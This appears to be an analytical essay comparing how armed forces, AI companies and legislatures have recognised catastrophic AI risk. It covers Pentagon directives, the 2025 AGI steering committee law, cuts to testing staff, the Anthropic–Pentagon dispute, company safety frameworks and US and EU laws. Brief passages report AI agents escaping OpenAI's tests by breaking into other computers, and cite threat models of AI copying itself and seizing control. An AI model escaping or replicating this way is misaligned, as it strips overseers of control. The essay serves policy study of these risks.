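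| Asbestos in Britain | Own technology (industry) | A factory inspector, 1898 | Government report, 1930 | Government, for a study of workers, 1928 | 30 |
| Bombers over Britain | Adversary | Armed forces and War Cabinet, 1917 | RAF and army planners, 1923 | Cabinet, for a home air force, 1923 | 6 |
| Attacks on US military networks | Both | Ware at RAND, 1967 | Reagan, in a secret directive, 1984 | Defense Department, for a testing centre, about 1980 | 13 |
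| Small armed drones | Adversary | Organisers of a Pentagon exercise, 2002 | Pentagon, in a request to Congress, 2016 | The same request, 2016 | 14, or 3 from the first popular quadcopter |
| Unauthorised use of US nuclear weapons | Own technology | Iklé at RAND, 1958 | Joint Committee, by early 1961 | White House and Congress, 1962 | 4 |
| Nuclear winter | Own technology | Crutzen and Birks, 1982 | Defense Department, as the law required, 1985 | Defense Department, for research, 1983 | 1 |
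| Global warming and Exxon | Own technology | Company scientists, 1977 | Leaders still stressed doubt in 2013 | Exxon, for its own forecasts, by 1981 | 4 |
| Global warming and US forces | Outside danger, plus their own emissions | Navy-funded scientists, by 1956 | Defense Department strategy, 2008 | Navy, for a task force, by 2010 | 54, or 20 from the 1990 paper |

The Pentagon paid for research on nuclear winter within about a year, sooner than it or the British Cabinet paid to meet either adversary threat. This is weak evidence that armed forces respond to their own hazards as quickly as to an adversary's, because $400,000 is a trivial sum for a defence department and a research programme gives leaders a reason to postpone a decision.

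Adversary threats and dangers in an institution's own technology differ more clearly in who forced the institution to respond. British officers planned air defences themselves, although ministers later had to overrule them on the number of fighters. Congress or the White House pressed for action on nuclear locks and nuclear winter, while senior officers or officials defended existing practice. Institutions were also slow to take costly action against adversary threats, so slowness does not neatly separate the two types.

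There are far too few cases to show whether the type of threat affects how quickly armed forces recognise it. Only two are clear adversary threats (bombers and drones), and only two are clear hazards from the forces' own technology (nuclear locks and nuclear winter). If the type of threat had no effect, the two adversary threats would still be the quickest two about one time in six. In the table, they are the slowest two if the delay for drones is measured from 2002, but measuring it from 2013 puts drones ahead of nuclear locks. The ranking is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on that start date.

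The choice of cases matters just as much. Most are American, all are well known, and several involve the same department. A historian could choose others that make armed forces look better. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created a strict safety programme within months, and it has never lost a submarine certified under it. This was quick, expensive action on a hazard in the Navy's own technology, but it came only after a disaster.

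Climate change complicates the idea that armed forces are quick to recognise rivals and slow to recognise their own hazards. Although climate change is not a rival, the Pentagon officially treated it as a danger while ExxonMobil's leaders were still stressing doubt and before Congress had passed a major climate law. The Pentagon was not quick, however, given how early the Navy had funded the science. Armed forces may be willing to recognise an outside danger even when nobody intends harm.

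The contrast within the Pentagon is more informative because it involves the same institution and the same science. In 1997 officials agreed that warming was dangerous but resisted limits on their own training and operations. They may have struggled to see their own aircraft as part of the problem, or they may have understood this and objected to what they would lose. These explanations are hard to separate because a service gains money for protecting a base from the sea but loses flying hours when it cuts fuel.

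Weinberger's report supports the explanation based on what a remedy would require an institution to give up. He was willing to consider remedies for nuclear winter when they involved new equipment, such as missile defences or warheads that explode underground and start fewer fires. If the same holds for AI, an armed force will acknowledge a danger in its own systems more readily when the remedy is a new monitoring programme than when it is a delay in using those systems.

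## What armed forces have written and done about AI catastrophe

In November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which set rules for autonomous weapons, although no disaster or act of Congress had forced it to. Once switched on, these weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the working group in the defense secretary's office that drafted the directive. It aimed to make "unintended engagements", such as attacks on civilians or friendly troops, rarer and less harmful. The directive lists possible causes, including coding errors, jammed signals and situations that nobody had foreseen.

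The directive shows that armed forces can address hazards in their own technology before outsiders complain. It also slightly slows the development and deployment of autonomous weapons. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defence act (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that standard by assessing the area, releasing the weapon and letting it operate alone, without anyone approving each attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need. Since December 2025 the department has had to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain why.

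The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons used the phrase "loss of control" to mean losing a weapon to "unauthorized parties", such as an enemy hacker. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and added a requirement that AI in weapons follow its ethical principles. Both versions exempt software for cyber operations. The AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 were software that broke into other computers, so the Pentagon's strictest rules on autonomy would not have applied to a similar Pentagon system.

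### General AI and nuclear weapons

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, reported to the Pentagon on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human intellectual work. The group wrote that most computer scientists found talk of an existential threat from AI "at best uninformed". It advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on AGI, which was not advancing quickly at the time.

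JASON was much more worried about weapon failure. Engineers had no good way to verify that a deep neural network, the kind of software behind most recent progress in AI, would behave as intended. The group thought this could stop the Pentagon from using such software in lethal systems.

JASON's view of AGI was reasonable given the systems of 2017. But an institution that spends little on a subject has few people who would notice when progress speeds up, so the Pentagon needed a plan for revisiting that view.

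The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The one that comes closest to addressing loss of control, "governable", commits the department to building systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to being able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways. An off switch is useful against a faulty targeting program, but less so against software that has copied itself to another network or whose unintended behaviour nobody has noticed.

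Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They worried most about China. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but wanted better testing and a public promise that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Several commissioners were technology executives, so the report is weak evidence of what military officers believed.

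Governments have since made that promise in several forms. In 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That same year, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

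The American commitment of 2022 is broader than the joint statement because it also covers the analysis that reaches the president. This matters because a false warning from an AI system could start a war even if a human made the final decision. These promises are the clearest official statements connecting military AI with mass death, but governments gave up little by making them, since no service was asking to let a machine make the decision to use nuclear weapons. They are also easy to drop. The American draft declaration on military AI of February 2023 included a nuclear commitment that was missing from the version other countries endorsed that November.

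### The steering committee on advanced AI

The strongest official push to plan for AGI came from Congress. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill that would have made the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (U.S. Senate, 2025). Congress included a version of the proposal in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, but gave the committee a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee.

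The text of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) gives the committee very senior members. The deputy secretary of defense chairs it jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the second-ranking officer of each service has a seat. It has six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and limiting the risks of systems more advanced than any that now exist, including AGI.
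2. Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI.
3. Assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study what advanced AI would do to the department's own networks and commanders.
5. Plan safeguards, including ways for humans to override AI.
6. Prepare defences against an adversary's advanced AI.

Only two of the six duties are specifically about adversaries. The fifth comes closer than anything else in American defence law to an instruction to plan for loss of control, although Congress required human decision-making to be preserved only "to the extent practical".

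Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. It must meet at least once every three months, report by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy principals may send subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the difficult questions for later.

The Pentagon had to set the committee up by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, public material did not show whether it had done so or whether the committee had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not prove that the Pentagon neglected the task. However, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief and one of the committee's members by law, had an obvious chance to discuss it six weeks after the deadline, and his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee did not mention the committee, AGI or loss of control.

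Some of the legislators who followed up had concerns other than loss of control. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, study how the country handles security and consider how someone might sabotage frontier models. A House amendment proposed in June would have given the Pentagon's AI office a standing duty to prepare for AGI.

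As with the locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s, members of Congress asked for protection against a hazard in American technology before the Pentagon's leaders publicly did. This time the Pentagon was required only to study the problem.

### Speed, staff and testing

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* followed in January 2026. (The administration uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.) The Department of War (2026) describes the military's adoption of AI as a race in which the United States must build on its lead over its adversaries. One sentence is almost a verbal statement of the threshold model: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

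In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. In a headquarters it can also mean agreement between offices, and Hegseth's sentence makes sense with either meaning. If he meant AI systems, he had noticed the danger and decided to accept it. He did not estimate either risk, so readers cannot check his comparison. A program that sorts invoices and an agent with access to weapons would also need very different thresholds for how much unreliability is acceptable.

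Other officials have been more specific about misuse. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that in June 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he was worried about companies releasing what amounted to cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's model Mythos. Michael thought the companies should be careful about how others could weaponise their models. Such misuse is a real catastrophic risk, but the danger in his account comes from the person using the model.

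According to Stanley's statement, by May AI tools had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. The department's platform for commercial AI had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. For Stanley, the remaining question was how to extend the technology to three million people.

The staff responsible for checking such systems had not grown to match. *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, Congress's auditor, examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its systems safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memorandum had authorised ten posts for the programme, including an ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. In April, 29 of the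 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete.

The council that coordinated the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), four parts of the department told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed with GAO that it should give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

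GAO also asked ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). The answers show that some projects had gone ahead without the written safeguards, though ten projects out of 378 cannot represent the whole department.

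These staffing figures are only indirect evidence about catastrophe. The Pentagon created Responsible AI partly to speed adoption by giving troops reasons to trust their software, and did not hire its staff to prevent loss of control. Even a fully staffed office might have done nothing about that danger. Still, the people who test and monitor ordinary systems are the most likely to notice strange behaviour, and an institution that leaves their posts empty will probably notice less.

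The AI office had also lost rank. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, to whom its head had reported directly for nearly four years, placed it under Michael's research directorate. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer* (2025) cites Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, who reads the move as a signal to the force that AI "isn't a priority". Supporters of the move thought that joining research to deployment would get AI to troops faster. Both sides were arguing about how to adopt AI. The office has since become the "Super Intelligence Office" under a presidential order.

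The cuts to weapons testing were much deeper. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work before troops receive them, to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had recovered to 45 by September. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives these figures from a GAO report and adds that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left oversight for ordinary reasons, such as completing their tests or being cancelled. The office also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while adding units for cyber and space.

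GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the testing office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office was watching only 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons projects. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case of this happening.

Hegseth defended the policy openly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is serious because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that is still being tested. American outposts without a working defence against drones are an example. The argument works best for simple equipment whose faults show up quickly and harm few people. Learning by use is poorly suited to an AI model that behaves well in trials but badly in some rare situation, especially when thousands of people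 rely on the same model.

Congress has ordered a separate assessment of the department's AI models, but the framework is not due until June 2027 and the assessments themselves not until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research are exempt, and these could include the most powerful.

The Pentagon can move faster when it wants a new capability. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the end of September 2026, and two months later the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines for creating it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

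### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon's leaders were prepared to fight Anthropic over two AI risks, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on classified networks, including in the Maven targeting system, and the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for either. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Hegseth's strategy had called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as GAO quotes it.

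In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and he offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability. He also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble a detailed picture of a person's life from scattered records that the government can legally buy.

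Pentagon officials replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that they did not want weapons without human involvement. They objected to a company having a veto. Elected leaders and their commanders answer for military operations. An officer who has to consult a supplier's usage policy during an operation could lose time or lives. A supplier could also change its policy after the armed forces had come to depend on its product.

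Each argument has a weakness. If the Pentagon had no plans for the prohibited uses, it would have lost little in the short term by giving them up. But Anthropic was asking the government to accept a private company's judgement on questions that legislatures normally settle, and outsiders could not easily check the company's claims about reliability. The Pentagon's directive permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so the disagreement was about a use that existing policy allows.

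On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy sabotage its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government relied on two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's concern about Anthropic's continuing ability to influence its models, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon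 case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's case depended on a fear of losing control of its AI to a company. "Loss of control" had a similar meaning in the 2012 directive, where the worry was that another party would take over the weapon. The fear is reasonable, because a headquarters that depends on one model is vulnerable to whoever can alter it. That dependence would also matter if the model began to behave in ways that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic intended, but the Pentagon's case was not about that danger.

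Anthropic's two limits were about surveillance and weapon failure, so the dispute does not show that the Pentagon dismisses loss of control in that sense. But suppliers that saw how Anthropic was treated may hesitate to warn the Pentagon that their products are unfit for some purpose.

### China, Britain and NATO

China's clearest official warning came from a civilian committee that sets national technical standards. Its AI safety framework, published in September 2024, described a future risk of AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. Neither the Pentagon's ethical principles nor its autonomous weapons directive describes loss of control so plainly. But the committee has no authority over the People's Liberation Army.

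China's diplomats published the country's main public paper on military AI in December 2021. They urged countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. These are also arguments for slowing down the United States, which was ahead, so they are uncertain evidence of what Chinese commanders fear. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence experts. Many of the experts doubted that China's armed forces could yet rely on AI, because of problems with data, networks and testing. They had some freedom to discuss these problems, and they recognised that weapons could fail.

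China has been inconsistent about commitments on military AI. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a document at a summit in Seoul that called for human control over nuclear weapons, two months before Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, but China and the United States did not.

British civilian officials were also ahead of the armed forces in writing about loss of control. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government promised to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI seriously and to work with defence and national security officials on catastrophic risks. The Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy in June 2022, and in November 2024 it issued detailed rules on dependable AI that make senior officers responsible for it. Both documents are mostly about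 using AI effectively, lawfully and safely. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, is part of the science ministry. Defence officials may reasonably have left loss of control to a specialist body, though an outside institute cannot easily inspect secret military systems.

In October 2021 NATO adopted six principles for the use of AI, in wording very close to the Pentagon's. They include a requirement that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A revised strategy in July 2024 put more emphasis on generative AI and on hostile uses such as disinformation. In 2025 the alliance bought a version of Maven for its own headquarters. All the members have to agree to a NATO strategy, so readers can learn little from the text about any one member's armed forces.

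| Document | A rival's AI | Failure of one's own weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| US autonomous weapons directive, 2012 and 2023 | Only enemy interference, such as jamming | Main subject | Hijacking by outsiders |
| JASON report, 2017 | Minor | A possible barrier to lethal use | Talk of existential threats dismissed |
| Pentagon ethical principles, 2020 | No | Yes | A way to switch systems off |
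| US commission on AI, 2021 | Main subject | Yes | Minor |
| US steering committee law, 2025 | Two of six duties | Effects on military networks | Human override of general AI |
| Pentagon AI strategy, 2026 | Main subject | Secondary to speed | One ambiguous phrase |
| Chinese position paper, 2021 | Warning against seeking absolute advantage | Yes | Human control of weapons |
| NATO AI strategy, 2021 | Yes | Yes | A way to switch systems off |

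Weapon failure appears in nearly every row of the table, probably because armed forces already had testers, safety rules and accident investigators who knew how to deal with it. Armed forces have written about their own systems failing for well over a decade, so the claim that they recognise only enemies as threats is wrong for AI. They have written much less about systems that act on goals of their own, and the table's most direct instruction to plan for AGI came from a legislature.

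### What classified planning could hide

Public documents may give a misleading picture, because governments have kept their responses to threats secret before, as with radar and computer security. The steering committee may put some of its findings in a classified annex. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that even the Pentagon's internal list of AI projects left out classified work.

Some people close to the armed forces have noticed the danger. Mitre and Predd (2025), at the RAND Corporation, included "artificial entities with agency" among five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10% chance of humans losing control of AI. Nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. Officials who hold such views could well be working on secret plans.

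But even a secret programme usually leaves some public traces. Parliament knew that the Tizard Committee existed, and anyone on the English coast could see the radar masts. Serious planning for loss of control of AI would need testers, specialists and authority to delay deployment, but since 2025 the Pentagon has cut its testing office, left Responsible AI posts empty and told its staff to move faster.

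A calculation with invented numbers suggests how much this should count. Suppose one begins by thinking it equally likely that the Pentagon does or does not have a serious classified programme on loss of control. Suppose also that the public record would look as it does with probability 0.4 if the programme existed, and 0.8 if it did not. The probability of a programme then becomes

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

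On these assumptions, the public record is a reason for doubt, but a one-in-three chance is still substantial. Someone who thinks a secret programme would leave fewer traces would use a number closer to 0.8 instead of 0.4, which would make the public record very weak evidence.

Secrecy can hide some steps of recognition better than others. A small group could write threat assessments, run wargames and spend a few million dollars without anyone outside knowing, but a decision to limit AI agents that people were using across the department would be harder to hide. Armed forces are most likely to have secret work on rivals, because they have obvious reasons to conceal a plan to detect or disable a Chinese system. They could have such a plan and still have done very little to prepare for failures in American systems.

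Some of this can be checked against the steering committee's report, which the law requires the deputy secretary to send to Congress by 31 January 2027. The deputy secretary must also publish the unclassified part.

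## What AI companies and legislatures have written and done about AI catastrophe

AI companies have written far more openly than armed forces about how their own systems could cause a catastrophe. Some of their founders warned of this before they had much to sell. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, ranked AI as the century's greatest risk, just ahead of an engineered disease. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and ten months later he helped to found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety.

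Staff at other large companies had noticed the danger too. In 2017 research leaders at Facebook and Apple endorsed the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for developing AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018). One principle calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised the meeting that produced the principles.

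### From warnings to promises

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Microsoft executives also signed, but no leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, did, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

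A year later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies did make commitments, including Meta, Amazon and the French company Mistral. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company set its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

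The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported in February 2025 that most of the sixteen companies had not fully kept the promise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later counted twelve published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu among the signatories that had published none. In mid-2026 outside reviewers were still asking both companies for a full framework.

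### How a safety framework works

A safety framework specifies a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, and a safeguard that the company must then add. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

Anthropic (2026) describes its rules for models that could help people with fairly modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests a model's knowledge of biology and has supported a long trial in a real laboratory. The required safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, include classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The company must also make it harder for outsiders to steal the model.

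Anthropic turned on these safeguards in May 2025 without knowing whether its model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests, which meant the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not show that it was high. The laboratory work took so long that better models were available before it finished, and its results were ambiguous. Anthropic calls this uncertainty the "zone of ambiguity".

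Anthropic reports that it added the safeguards at "reasonable costs" to its operations, so under the threshold model it was right to add them despite the doubt. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without firm evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Neither decision shows whether a company would stop selling a profitable model on equally uncertain evidence.

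### Promises loosened and postponed

Companies began to loosen their safety rules as their models approached the thresholds those rules set. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its rules to let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In May, eight days before activating its Level 3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed that level's security requirement so that its protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model.

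The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with two lists, one of measures it would take whatever its rivals did and one of measures it thought the whole industry should take. It also began publishing a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as non-binding.

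Anthropic gave three reasons: nobody could reliably tell when a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less willing to regulate, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a study in which RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model was "currently not possible". Anthropic had left its rules for later levels largely undefined, hoping to work them out as it learned more.

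These are real obstacles, but Anthropic knew about some of them when it made the promise. In its 2026 announcement, the company acknowledges that it always expected the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible without help from governments. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast. A promise to pause is most useful when it has become hard to keep. However, a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, and that risk was just as real in 2023.

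In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "Superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, and one of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. Companies fund safety work before they take costly action, as theories of firms predict, but OpenAI withdrew the resources before taking such action.

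### Comparing the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded them on evidence available up to 3 June 2026, drawn from public documents and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on an American scale from 0 to 4.3. Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed.

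All nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) did worst on "existential safety", which includes their plans for keeping control of highly advanced AI. In the two-page version of the index, no company has more than a D+ in this category and six have an F. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

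The institute is independent of the companies but not neutral about AI. It organised an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and several of its reviewers have warned of catastrophe for years. Reviewers can also give a company more credit when it publishes more. But the finding about pauses is hard to attribute to bias, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of Anthropic's policy.

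The three companies whose leaders warned early have the three highest grades. Musk had also warned about AI since at least 2014, but the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company, xAI. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, yet the company has published a framework with provisions on loss of control and rose from sixth place to fourth. The reviewers say Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the danger. The Chinese companies mostly defer to their government's rules, and the reviewers describe this strategy for controlling advanced AI as "complete passivity".

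### Who first raised the danger in each legislature

On 9 April 2003 the Science Committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on nanotechnology, the engineering of very small structures. Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, wondered whether the next intelligence would be "our prodigy or our competitor or a bit of both". He asked the four witnesses how soon any branch of the technology might surpass human intelligence. According to the House transcript, three answered 26 years, 45 years, and 25 to 30 years, and the fourth, the political theorist Langdon Winner, said "I hope never".

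In *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence*, Sherman (2007) called engineered intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons". He had urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to design computers without self-awareness, or at least without "ambition", by which he meant an instinct to survive and a desire to affect the world. He also reported that the consensus at the 2003 hearing had been about 25 years, although only two of the four witnesses had given a figure near that. On 28 April 2023, he was still asking the House for rules on "self-aware and ambitious" intelligence (Congressional Record, 2023).

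Sherman spoke seven years before DeepMind was founded, so companies were not the first institution where someone noticed the danger. But he was repeating what futurists had told him, whereas company researchers could later describe faults in systems they had built.

A 2016 draft report on robots by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge humanity's ability to control its creation and ensure "the survival of the species" (quoted in CNN, 2016). One amendment, recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, replaced "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective". By January 2017, the passage in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) said only that AI could surpass human intellect in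 the long term. The committee had removed the reference to survival, but it still wanted research into long-term risks and a guarantee of human control over intelligent machines "at all times".

California's legislature was the first of these bodies to state the danger as a whole. In August 2018 it adopted a resolution by Kevin Kiley, a Republican member, supporting the Asilomar principles. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (California Legislature, 2018) includes the principle on catastrophic risk. The state senate passed the resolution unanimously, which was easy because it was not binding. Kiley presented it partly as good for the state's competitiveness.

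| Legislature | Early warning | First binding rule on catastrophic risk | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Sherman, 2003 | None by mid-2026 | 23 so far |
| European Parliament | Delvaux, 2016 | AI Act, 2024 | 8 |
| California | Kiley, 2018 | Frontier AI law, 2025 | 7 |
| New York | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in a 2025 bill | The same bill, 2025 | Under 1 |
| UK Parliament | House of Commons science committee, by 2023 | None by mid-2026 | 3 so far |

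A more thorough search of the archives might find earlier warnings, especially in New York and London, which would make the delays longer. The American figure also counts from one member's remarks, made when nobody was close to building such a machine. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress had gone less than four years without a binding rule.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

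The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act had no special rules for general-purpose models. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT had made such models famous, negotiators settled the duties for those with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker of such a model must test it, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which Meta refused to sign. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must assess.

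The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. It still covers a model sold to the public, even if an army also buys it. European legislators thus left armed forces to supervise the hazards in AI they use only for military purposes.

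California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, in 2024. Written by Senator Scott Wiener, it would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, keep a way to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size rather than their use and could give the public a false sense of security.

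Wiener's milder version of the bill became law in September 2025, with Anthropic's support. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition explicitly includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control.

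New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The original bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that ban out of it. The law takes effect in January 2027.

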